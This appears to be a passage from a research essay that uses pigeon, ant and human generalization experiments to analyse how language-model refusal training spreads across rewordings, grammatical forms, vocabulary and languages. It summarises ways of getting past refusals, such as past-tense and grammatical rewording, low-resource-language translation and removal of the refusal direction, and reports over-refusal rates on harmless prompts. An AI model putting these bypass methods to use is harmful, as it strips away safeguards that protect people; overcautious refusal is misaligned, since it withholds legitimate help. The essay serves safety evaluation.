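A pigeon experiment by Hearst and Poppen, reported in *Steepened generalization gradients after massed extinction to the CS*, fits the interpretation that massed extinction reduces pecking without tying the reduction to a particular tilt. All the birds earned rewards for pecking at a vertical line. One group then had 20 minutes of extinction with the vertical line, another had 20 minutes with a horizontal line, and a third had none. Both extinguished groups had steeper gradients than the third, meaning that their pecking fell off more sharply as the line tilted away from vertical. Inhibition centered on the vertical line should have flattened the peak there, whereas a similar reduction at every tilt could produce the steeper curve. For example, if pecking fell by 40 at both tilts, from 100 to 60 at vertical and from 60 to 20 at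 horizontal, the ratio between them would rise from 1.7 to 3.

Inhibition can also develop without extinction. Richards (1978), in *Inhibitory control by one stimulus*, trained pigeons with two stimuli, with a reward available about every five minutes during each. He then made rewards available about every 30 seconds during one of them. The other stimulus became inhibitory, although its reward rate had not changed. When rewards were available only about once a minute during the richer stimulus, the gradients had no consistent shape. The contrast in reward rates, and not just the absence of reward, seems to create inhibitory control.

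Training data for language models usually contain such a contrast, either between harmful and ordinary prompts or between the forget set and the retain set. But the contrast can be on the wrong dimension. A retain set of cooking questions would teach a model to distinguish questions about lock-picking from questions about cooking, which wouldn't help it distinguish a burglar's question from one asked by someone locked out of their own house.

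### Whether extinction spreads less than learning

Experiments with people suggest that suppression spreads less far than the behavior it suppresses, although broad inhibitory gradients might suggest the reverse. *Generalization Gradients for Acquisition and Extinction in Human Contingency Learning* (2006) describes two experiments in which volunteers learned that one stimulus predicted an outcome. In the first, five groups then saw a second stimulus, which was more similar to the original for some groups than for others. Their responses to it traced the gradient of learning. The experimenters then extinguished the response to the second stimulus and presented the original again. The amount by which the response recovered in each group gave the gradient of extinction.

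The second experiment extinguished the response to the original stimulus and then tested similar stimuli. In one group, these brought the response back, so the learning had apparently spread somewhat further than the extinction.

This is consistent with the pigeon results. In Jenkins and Harrison's design, pitch affected inhibition but not excitation, so they could observe the inhibitory gradient on its own. In the human experiments, the same stimulus had first predicted the outcome and then stopped predicting it, so the response that remained at each test stimulus depended on both the excitatory and inhibitory gradients and on how they combined.

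An experiment on ants bears on how they combine. Perez, Nowotny and colleagues (2016), in *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, taught ants that one odor came with sugar, and taught others the same while pairing a second odor with bitter quinine. Subtracting an inhibitory gradient from an excitatory one explained the second group's responses only partly. Multiplication fit much better:

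$$R = E \times (1 - I).$$

Here $R$ is the probability that an ant responds, $E$ is the probability that the odor excites the response, and $I$ is the probability that the odor inhibits it. An ant responds only if the odor excites the response and does not inhibit it.

If inhibition removes a proportion of excitation, a response can recover at a similar stimulus even when inhibition has spread more widely than excitation. Suppose that, from the trained stimulus to a similar one, excitation falls from 1.00 to 0.61 and inhibition falls from 0.90 to 0.72. Inhibition has declined by a fifth and excitation by almost two fifths, yet the response rises from 0.10 to 0.17. A recovered response is therefore weak evidence that extinction spreads less widely than excitation, unless the experimenter knows how the two combine.

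Direct estimates of the widths also conflict. In the ants, the fitted inhibitory gradients were narrower than the excitatory ones. Kahnt and Tobler (2016), in *Dopamine regulates stimulus generalization in the human hippocampus*, found the reverse in people. Their volunteers learned that a striped patch at one angle sometimes paid 20 cents and a patch at a slightly different angle never did. Among those who had taken a placebo, the fitted width was 30.6 for inhibition and 24.6 for excitation. I can find no general rule here that would let a developer assume suppression spreads more widely, or less widely, than the behavior it suppresses.

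Extinction can spread between stimuli that look nothing alike if they belong to the same category, though not equally well in both directions. Vervoort, Vervliet and colleagues (2014), in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction within a Novel Arbitrary Stimulus Category*, taught 35 students to sort abstract figures into two groups of four. The figures in a group did not look alike, and the students learned the grouping only by matching each figure to one central member. One figure then came with a mild electric shock on eight of ten trials. The students also came to expect shocks from the other figures in its group, though less strongly.

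The experimenters next showed half of the students the figure that had been paired with a shock, 15 times without a shock. These students came to expect fewer shocks from that figure and from the rest of its group. The other students saw a different member of the group 15 times without a shock. They stopped expecting a shock from that member but still expected one from the original figure and from a further member of the group. Part of the difference may have arisen because the students had expected fewer shocks from the related figure to begin with, so they were less surprised when none came and had less to learn.

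### Spence's account of peak shift

Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 that discrimination training creates an excitatory gradient around the rewarded stimulus and an inhibitory gradient around the unrewarded one, and that the animal's response is the difference between them. Put the rewarded stimulus at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1, and let both gradients be Gaussian:

$$E(x) = e^{-x^2/2}, \qquad I(x) = 0.6\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2}.$$

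The table gives the response under Spence's subtraction and under the multiplication that fit the ants.

| Position | Excitation | Inhibition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.09 |
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
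| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Subtracting inhibition from excitation gives a response of 0.64 at the rewarded stimulus, but the response peaks at about 0.70 at a stimulus value near 0.35, which the animal has never encountered. This effect, called peak shift, happens because the excitation curve is a Gaussian, which is almost flat at its top. A small step from the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one, reduces excitation only slightly and reduces inhibition more.

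The peak shift depends on the gradient's flat top. If the gradients of excitation and inhibition both followed Shepard's exponential with the same rate of decline, excitation would fall sharply on either side of the rewarded stimulus, and the peak would stay at that stimulus. Kahnt and Tobler's volunteers showed a peak shift, and a Gaussian model fit their responses better than an exponential one.

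Hanson tested Spence's account on pigeons in an experiment published in 1959. *The post-discrimination gradient as a function of discrimination training* (Gray, 1970) reports that every bird was rewarded for pecking at 550 nm, and that the unrewarded color was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group. Of the 24 birds with discrimination training, 21 showed a peak shift.

Other predictions of Spence's account did worse. It implies that the peak should move further and get lower as the two training colors get closer together. Hanson thought the peak had moved further, but Gray points out that the average gradient peaked at 540 nm in all four groups. In the worked example, moving the unrewarded stimulus from −1 to −0.5 shifts the peak only from 0.35 to 0.39 but lowers its height from 0.70 to 0.52. Hanson's results did not confirm the predicted drop in height.

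The flat and tent-shaped gradients that Jenkins and Harrison found with rewarded tones are even harder to explain by subtraction. Subtracting inhibition around the unrewarded 950 Hz tone from a flat gradient only creates a dip there, so the birds that had learned the discrimination should have pecked freely at 3,500 Hz, but they didn't. Multiplication has the same problem. Discrimination training must have changed the excitatory gradient itself, perhaps by teaching the birds to attend to pitch. Vervliet, Iberico and colleagues, in *Generalization gradients in human predictive learning*, likewise found sharper gradients in people who had first learned a discrimination.

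Peak shift is also less dependable than Hanson's results with 21 birds suggest. Gray tried to reproduce it with tilted lines instead of colors, and none of his 15 experimental birds showed it, though other experimenters had found it with lines. He also describes two experiments by Terrace. In one, the unrewarded stimulus appeared so briefly at first that the birds almost never pecked at it, and they learned the discrimination without showing a peak shift. In the other, all four birds showed the shift after 30 sessions, but only two did after 45 and one after 60.

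### Similarity and rules

Hanson's pigeons preferred 540 nm to the rewarded 550 nm, but their pecking dropped sharply by 530 nm. This drop suggests that the birds were responding to similarity, because a bird following the rule "the shorter the wavelength, the better" would have kept pecking.

People often follow such rules. After learning to distinguish two levels of brightness, they tend to be most accurate at the extremes, which are least like the training stimuli but easiest to classify as bright or dark. Livesey and McLaren (2009), in *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, made the rule hard to find by using two very similar greens, one slightly yellower and one slightly bluer, and separating them with an unrelated task. The gradient was peak-shifted early in the test and later rose toward the extremes. In a second experiment, the early peak shift was related to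 people being unable to say how the two greens differed. Seeing a wider range of colors during the test apparently helped them find the rule.

An average gradient may have a shape that no individual shows, so its peak can mislead. Lee, Hayes and Lovibond asked volunteers what rule they had used to judge shades between green and blue. People who reported judging by similarity had a gradient that peaked at the trained shade, while those who reported a rule such as "the bluer, the more likely" had one that kept rising. The average over everyone was peak-shifted. Suppose half the volunteers rate the trained shade, the next shade and the most extreme shade at 80, 70 and 40, and the other half rate them at 50, 70 and 90. The averages are 65, 70 and 65, so the average peaks at the middle shade even though neither half rated it highest.

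The same could happen with refusals averaged over several families of prompts, so an experimenter should plot each family separately. The form of the question also matters. Lee and colleagues expected yes-or-no decisions to produce steeper, more rule-like curves than ratings do. A refusal count is a series of yes-or-no decisions, while the probability the model assigns to refusing is closer to a rating.

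### Predictions for language models

Weisman and Palmer's comparison would be easy to repeat with a model. One copy would train on a shuffled mixture of harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with answers, and another would train on the same examples with all the ordinary prompts first. Both copies would have to refuse the trained harmful prompts equally often. If models behave like pigeons, the shuffled copy should refuse less often as prompts get further from the harmful examples, while the other copy should refuse at about the same rate at any distance. More training on the shuffled mixture should also make refusals fall more steeply with distance, as it did in Farthing and Hearst's experiment.

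Vervoort and colleagues' results suggest choosing training examples on which the unwanted behavior is strong. Training a model not to answer a request that it almost always answers should carry over to related requests that it answers less often, but training on those related requests may not change how it responds to the first. If this difference comes only from how much there is to learn in each case, it should shrink when the model starts out answering both requests equally often.

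More examples may narrow suppression rather than widen it. Lee and colleagues discuss an experiment by Hendrickson and others in which people saw either 4 or 12 members of a category. Seeing 12 narrowed generalization when people were learning one category and widened it when they were learning two. By analogy, adding harmful prompts to a set that contains nothing else might narrow the range of requests a model refuses, while adding them to a set that also contains permitted requests might widen it.

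If peak shift occurs in language models, training on contrast examples, which pair helpful answers with harmless prompts close to the forbidden ones, should move the strongest refusals past the forbidden prompts used in training, to prompts even less like the harmless ones. This prediction is shaky because it fails if the model's generalization gradients are exponential. The shift may also depend on making errors during training, since Terrace's pigeons learned with almost no errors and showed no peak shift. A model that learns from written refusals never has to give the forbidden answer during training, whereas one that learns by trial and error does. If errors matter to models as they did to pigeons, only trial-and-error training should produce the shift.

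For safety, it matters more how a model responds to requests far more harmful than those it was trained on. A model with no earlier refusal training could learn to refuse moderately harmful requests and answer slightly milder ones. If it has learned a rule about harm, it should refuse the most dangerous requests at least as reliably. If it relies on similarity, refusals should peak near the trained examples and then decline as requests become more harmful. The model might then refuse to help open a neighbor's door but explain how to rob a bank.

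## Refusals across rewordings of the same request

Rewordings are the simplest test of whether suppression spreads beyond the trained examples, because a developer who wants a model to refuse a request wants the model to refuse it however it is worded. In the ideal case, which *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) calls strong structural safety generalization, a safe response to one input guarantees a safe response to every other input with the same meaning. The generalization gradient would then be flat across all rewordings of a harmful request and would fall only where the meaning changed.

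To test for this, experimenters need a rule for when two prompts have the same meaning. Broomfield and colleagues require the prompts to have similar sentence embeddings, or to differ by a clearly specified change that reasonably preserves meaning, such as splitting one message over several turns of a conversation. The prompts must also be equally harmful. Otherwise, a question about picking a neighbor's lock and one about picking your own could count as the same request.

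### The past-tense result

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion used a program to rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, gave harmful answers to 1 percent of the direct requests. With 20 past-tense attempts per request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 88 percent of the requests. That figure is based on GPT-4's judgments, and with two other judges it was 65 and 73 percent.

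The best of 20 attempts overstates how much a typical rewording lowers refusal. A model that independently refused each rewording with 90 percent probability would also comply at least once in 20 attempts 88 percent of the time. Each attempt also drew a new response at random, so repeating the same wording might have produced some of the gain.

In this case the average effect was large anyway, because a single attempt succeeded for 57 percent of requests. But the requests differed a great deal. If every attempt had a 57 percent chance of success on every request, at least one of three attempts would have succeeded for 92 percent of requests, and at least one of 20 for practically all. Instead, all 20 attempts failed for 12 of the 100 requests.

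Putting requests in the future tense worked less often than putting them in the past tense, succeeding on 61 percent of requests after 20 attempts. Both changes take about the same number of edits, so edit distance would not have predicted the difference.

### Retests on newer models

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) extended the test from tense to other grammatical forms. They rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other forms, including statements and several kinds of question, and tried each version ten times on 16 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model gave harmful answers to more requests in at least one other form than when they were phrased as commands. The increase for the worst form ranged from 15 percentage points for Tulu-3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the bigger increase, so larger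 models were not reliably safer.

These increases combine the worst of seven forms with the best of ten tries. For a smaller model, Gemma-2 2B, the paper also gives results for one try per prompt. The worst form increased harmful answers by 24 points with one try, compared with 60 points over ten. With one try, Gemma refused all 100 commands and between 76 and 98 of the 100 requests in each other form, with an average of 86. Changing the form therefore lowered refusal by 14 points on average, less than a quarter of the 60-point increase.

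Grammar also affected how Gemma treated harmless look-alikes. It refused 25 percent of those written as commands and 30 percent of those written as statements, but 8 to 17 percent in the other forms. It also refused harmful requests most often when they were written as commands or statements. Changing the form seems to have raised or lowered refusal for both kinds of prompt, without making the model better at telling them apart.

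An average refusal rate can also hide large differences between requests. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tested 25 variants of each of 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused. GPT-4o refused 95.6 percent of its variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7 percent, but 28 percent of GPT-4o's prompts and 32 percent of GPT-4.1's had at least one variant that the model complied with in full or in part. All 71 of GPT-4o's failures came from 18 prompts. If the failures had been spread at random, about two thirds of its 65 prompts would have had at least one.

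The type of content requested mattered more than how Heverin varied the prompts. No variant got either model to write malware code, while requests for text related to ransomware succeeded 16 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 24 percent with GPT-4.1. The study is small. Some variants also asked for a more general description than the original prompt did, so not every failure to refuse involved an equivalent request.

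How often GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, complied with unsafe requests also varied with their style. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested it with the 20 styles of *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of 440 unsafe instructions that GPT-4 had paraphrased in various ways. GPT-5.5 carried out about 17 percent of the original instructions and 26 percent in the worst style. This 9-point gap is much smaller than the one for GPT-4o in 2024, but the requests and rewordings were different, so it doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem. Some of the 20 styles also add an argument for complying, which changes more than the wording.

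Rewording a request sometimes justifies a different response. For example, a model might reasonably refuse a question about a hateful claim less often than the claim itself, because the question doesn't endorse the claim. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) separated the effect of losing the endorsement from the effect of the question form. Across 108 sets of matched prompts, Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused 32 direct statements but only 9 of the same claims phrased as questions. When another part of the message restored the endorsement, it refused 21. This reversed only about half of the drop, whereas refusals should have returned to about 32 if they depended on meaning alone.

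### Harm and alarming vocabulary

Another possibility is that models refuse harmful requests because the requests contain alarming words. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test used four groups of 120 prompts, one for each combination of harmful or harmless requests with or without alarming words. Kwon pre-registered the test, fixing the plan in advance, including the list of alarming words and the label for each prompt. The table shows how often the model refused.

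| | Alarming words | No alarming words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless requests | 59% | 8% |

The model refused every harmful request with or without alarming words, so its refusals can't have depended on those words alone. The words still mattered for harmless requests, but 59 percent is probably too high an estimate of their effect. The harmless prompts with alarming words came from a collection built to provoke mistaken refusals, while the other harmless prompts came from a collection of ordinary instructions. The two groups also differ in style and topic.

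The harmful prompts all came from one collection, which makes that comparison fairer. But Kwon sorted existing prompts by vocabulary and did not rewrite them, so the prompts without alarming words are not rewordings of the prompts with them. The experiment shows that the model can refuse harmful requests that contain no alarming words, but not that it refuses every version of the same request.

The 100 percent rates would also hide a small effect. In Kwon's logistic regression, the coefficient was 5.12 for harm and 2.20 for vocabulary, but comparing them means little. When a model refuses every harmful prompt, the data set no upper limit on the harm coefficient, so its value depends on how the fitting procedure keeps it finite.

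A repeat on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily, avoided this ceiling. That model refused 66 percent of harmful prompts with alarming words and 59 percent of those without. If the groups again had 120 prompts each, the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points and could easily be due to chance. SmolLM2 refused 12 percent of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 59 percent for Qwen.

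A result from one small model is enough to disprove a claim about all models, such as the claim that refusal always requires alarming words. But a developer can't use it to predict how strongly vocabulary affects a larger model, or even another model of about the same size, as the difference between 59 and 12 percent shows. The prompts are also blunt instructions, close to the commands that Gemma always refused. A model could reliably refuse these requests, whatever their vocabulary, and still fail to refuse them when the grammar changes.

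Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed single words in prompts, which is a better test of wording. They took harmless prompts that a model had refused, used the model's internal states to find the most influential word, and replaced it with a synonym that had no association with harm. A separate judge checked that the meaning was the same. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 points across eight models, but changed by no more than 2 points when they replaced a word that their method had identified as unimportant. Because they selected the most influential words, the larger figures don't show the effect of a typical substitution.

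Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 harmful prompts that all eight models had answered, and refusal rates rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. In a separate chat, one model could often identify the word as an accidental insertion, even though the word made it refuse more often.

They also came close to the kind of prediction that would make a generalization gradient useful. They ranked words by how far each word shifted a model's hidden states in the direction typical of alarming words, then added 40 of the words to new prompts. In the seven models they used to confirm the method, the rank correlation between a word's place in the ranking and the change in refusal was 0.54 to 0.96. The ranking was based on differences between alarming and neutral words, not on counts of refusals, so it largely avoids the circularity problem. But it reflects how far a word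 shifts the hidden states in that direction, not how far a prompt is from the trained examples.

### ParaGuard and its measures of confusion

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025), Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan looked for models that answer one wording of a harmless request and refuse another. They built a collection called ParaGuard by taking 2,000 seed prompts from three existing tests of over-refusal and using a program to generate five rewordings of each. They kept a rewording only if its embedding similarity to its seed was at least 0.60, its character overlap with the seed was at most 90 percent by a standard measure, and a group of safety classifiers gave it a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70.

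A plain refusal rate can't show whether a model is consistent, so Anonto and colleagues compare each refused prompt $r$ with the five accepted prompts $a$ whose embeddings are most similar to it. Each pair gets a confusion score:

$$CS(a,r) = 0.4\,D + 0.1\,P + 0.5\,L.$$

Here $D$ is the average difference between the embeddings of the two prompts' tokens, and $P$ is the average difference between the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. $L$ is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The Confusion Index of a refused prompt is the average of its five scores, and the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts whose index is at least 0.75:

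$$CI(r) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_a CS(a,r), \qquad CR = \frac{\text{number of refused prompts with } CI(r) \ge 0.75}{\text{number of refused prompts}}.$$

A refused prompt whose five scores are 0.71, 0.74, 0.77, 0.78 and 0.80 has a Confusion Index of 0.76 and counts toward the Confusion Rate. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Prompts refused | Mean Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
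|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen3 8B refuse similar shares of the prompts, but their Confusion Rates differ by a factor of about 100. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen3's refusals are far more consistent.

Much of the difference comes from the cutoff. The two models' average indexes are only 0.084 apart, but the cutoff of 0.75 falls near the middle of GPT-3.5's scores and above almost all of Qwen3's. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve with the spread the paper reports, a cutoff of 0.70 would give Confusion Rates of about 96 percent for GPT-3.5 and 19 percent for Qwen3, shrinking the gap from a hundredfold to fivefold.

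A more serious problem is that the confusion score rises as the two prompts become less alike. If a model accepted one prompt and refused an identical one, all three differences would be zero, and so would the score, even though this is the clearest possible inconsistency. Qwen3's low rate could therefore mean that its refused prompts are very similar to prompts it accepts, which would make its refusals harder to justify.

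The five accepted prompts can also come from anywhere in the collection. The calculation sets no minimum similarity, so none of them has to be a rewording of the refused prompt. A model that refuses most prompts, like Llama 2, has fewer accepted ones to compare with, so its nearest matches will tend to be less similar to the refused prompt and its scores higher.

### Whether a similarity of 0.60 holds meaning fixed

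The measures depend on each rewording keeping the meaning of its seed, and the cosine similarity threshold of 0.60 only weakly ensures this, since it allows an angle of up to 53 degrees between the two embeddings. Two prompts about the same topic can meet this threshold while differing in who does what to whom, or in whether the owner has given permission.

ParaGuard's own results suggest that changes of meaning affect the Confusion Rate. Anonto and colleagues identified 436 prompts that shared many characters with their seeds but had relatively low embedding similarity, and they describe these prompts as having drifted in meaning. On Mistral 7B, this group had the highest Confusion Rate of any, 64 percent. That rate comes from only about 14 refusals, so the group's exact rank is unreliable. Still, a measure of inconsistency across equivalent prompts should not count prompts whose meaning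 has changed.

Passing the safety check doesn't show that two prompts are equally harmful either. A seed and its rewording can both pass with risk scores of 0.30 and 0.70, and some rewordings deliberately soften or harden key words. A model that refuses only the riskier version might be responding to a real difference in harmfulness.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) used stricter checks. Each paraphrase was judged separately on whether it kept the same meaning, preserved the limits of the task, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. Of 285 paraphrases, 262 passed. Without such checks, even carefully written paraphrases can fail to be equivalent. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* (2026), researchers wrote five versions of a message disputing a model's answer. One led the models to abandon their answer 0.9 percent of the time, while three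 others appeared to do so 25 to 30 percent of the time. Those three left out an explicit request to reconsider, and many of the apparent reversals were actually objections to an assumption in the message.

A simpler measure would avoid several of ParaGuard's problems. Suppose each request has six wordings that people have confirmed to be equivalent, and a model refuses $k$ of them. If an experimenter picks two of the six at random, the chance that the model treats them differently is

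$$\frac{k(6-k)}{15}.$$

Suppose two models each receive 100 requests, with each request worded six ways. One model refuses all six wordings of 5 requests, and the other refuses one wording of each of 30 requests. Both refuse 5 percent of the 600 prompts, but the average chance that two wordings of the same request get different results is zero for the first model and 10 percent for the second. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends reporting consistency across equivalent variants alongside the usual results.

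### Training on more wordings

Adding rewordings that are missing from the training data can make refusals more consistent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewordings of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. They also included varying numbers of ordinary conversations to limit over-refusal.

| Refusals as a share of the added training data | Harmful requests answered within 20 past-tense attempts | Harmless look-alikes refused |
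|---|---:|---:|
| No added training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training the model to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests carried over to past-tense versions of 50 new ones, so the original weakness came from a gap in the training examples that a few hundred additions could fill. The added training also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Raising the share of refusals in the training examples above 5 percent did not improve protection further but nearly tripled the refusals of harmless prompts.

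Klerings and colleagues found a similar gap in three public training datasets, where commands greatly outnumbered other grammatical forms. Training on more varied grammar reduced the harmful-answer rate for the worst form from 85 to 8 percent without degrading the model's general capabilities.

Another approach changes the prompt instead of the model. Broomfield and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each input as a plain English instruction before passing it to the model that would answer it. This brings an unusual prompt closer to the trained examples, so the suppression doesn't have to spread as far. In their tests, it increased refusals of harmful inputs without causing over-refusal of harmless ones. But it works only if the rewriting preserves the meaning. If the rewritten question about the lock leaves out whose door it is, the model will answer or refuse a different request.

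## Refusals across languages

Translating a request changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning, so it is a harder test of generalization than rewording the request in English. If a model trained to refuse only the English request about the neighbor's lock also refuses the French version, the refusal must depend on something the two sentences share inside the model. If refusal depended only on meaning, the generalization gradient would be flat across every language the model understands.

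### How English training reaches other languages

Developers do most safety training in English, but the parameters they change also process every other language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) cites earlier evidence that models often represent an idea similarly across languages, and that models trained mainly on English often use English as an intermediate step. If a French request and its English equivalent produce similar hidden states partway through the model, training that turns those states into a refusal should affect both requests. This shared effect should weaken as the hidden states become less similar.

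Refusal rates vary widely between languages. Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to put 572 harmful English prompts into 13 other languages and tested them on three safety-trained models. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model did not refuse in nine of the languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| French | 2.3 | 12.4 | 1.9 |
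| Russian | 3.8 | 9.6 | 2.6 |
| Arabic | 6.1 | 16.3 | 3.8 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 11.9 | 14.9 | 3.1 |
| Japanese | 25.0 | 22.2 | 5.4 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

The models refused nearly as often in French and Russian as in English, but much less often in Yoruba, a West African language. These rates don't show how much of the refusal carried over from English, because the developers may have included some of the other languages in safety training.

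Newer models differ in whether they refuse harmful requests more reliably in English or in other languages. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on 200 harmful requests in English and on versions of them in 59 other languages. Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to about half a percent of the prompts both in English and in the other languages. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the rate was zero in English and 13.7 percent in the other languages, while for Llama 3.3 70B it was 13.0 percent in English and 5.3 percent in the others. In English, Olmo tied for the lowest rate of the eight models and Llama had the highest, but in the other languages Olmo had the highest.

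An overall result can hide such a gap in a closed model too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safety training. Neither finding shows how refusals vary by language. If 2 percent of the harmful prompts in a test were in Yoruba, and a model answered 80 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest, its overall rate would be only 2.6 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and the same caution applies to languages.

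### Whether languages share a refusal direction

To find what the languages have in common inside the models, Wang and colleagues averaged the hidden states for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and took the difference between the averages as the refusal direction. Removing this direction from a model's hidden states stops most refusals. When they removed the direction computed from English prompts, the models answered far more harmful prompts in all the other languages. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma already answered 57 percent of harmful prompts, the figure rose to 87 percent. Directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai prompts worked about as well as the English one.

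Even if the languages share a refusal direction, the models refuse much less in some of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful and harmless prompts being harder to tell apart outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which rises to a maximum of 1 as two groups become more distinct. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English but only 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai.

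Their figures for Yoruba don't fit this explanation. Llama's silhouette score for Yoruba was 0.32, better than for German, yet it refused about 97 percent of the German prompts and 17 percent of the Yoruba ones. Qwen2.5 shows the same mismatch. The score measures only how distinct the groups are, so harmful Yoruba prompts could form a clear group and still lie outside the region where the model refuses. Another experiment fits this possibility. They computed the average difference between the harmful prompts a model answered and those it refused. Shifting the answered prompts by that difference made the model refuse nearly all of them.

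Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very few computing resources, such as digital text and software. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model answered in each language after Ivanova removed a direction computed from one of the languages.

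| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian prompts | Bashkir prompts | Tajik prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing the English direction stopped nearly all refusals in Bashkir, but removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English. Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That seems too strong, because removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled the share of Belarusian prompts that the model answered and raised the English share from 5 to 33 percent.

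The effects on Bashkir and Tajik prompts are hard to measure because the model already answered most of them. Ivanova divides each change in the share of prompts answered by the largest possible increase, much as the normalized measure of suppression does. For Bashkir, that increase is only 12 points, so the 16-point drop after removing the Bashkir direction becomes −1.30. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies small errors. The Bashkir direction is probably a poor estimate too. When a model refuses only 12 percent of harmful prompts in a language, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts contains little information about refusal and may mostly reflect their different topics.

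*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, by Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), reports even weaker links to English. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and wrote versions adapted to local culture. For each language $\ell$, Oppong and colleagues then computed how much of the English refusal direction $r_{en}$ appears in $r_\ell$, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in that language:

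$$\text{retained share} = \frac{r_{en}\cdot r_\ell}{r_{en}\cdot r_{en}}.$$

The share is 100 percent if the two differences are identical, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. For the translated prompts in Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models, the share was between −7 and 9 percent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 27 percent for Swahili in Llama. The local versions gave similar results, so the language mattered much more than the cultural content.

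The retained share depends on length as well as direction. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine between the English and Swahili differences was 0.46, and the Swahili difference was about 59 percent as long as the English one. Multiplying these gives the retained share of 27 percent. Oppong and colleagues measured hidden states, not answers, and the share may be a poor guide to behavior. Based on the share, Llama should be safer in Swahili than in Hausa or Amharic. But when Neuwinger and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with different prompts, it gave harmful answers to 17 percent of them in Swahili, 15 percent in Amharic and 9 percent in Hausa.

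The three papers report different results on how closely refusal directions align across languages. Wang and colleagues report that the directions are roughly parallel, including for Yoruba, whereas Ivanova finds that the Yoruba direction diverges from the English one. Oppong and colleagues report cosines that are mostly near zero. The three studies used different models and prompts, and the choice of layer also matters. Ivanova compared directions at layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25.

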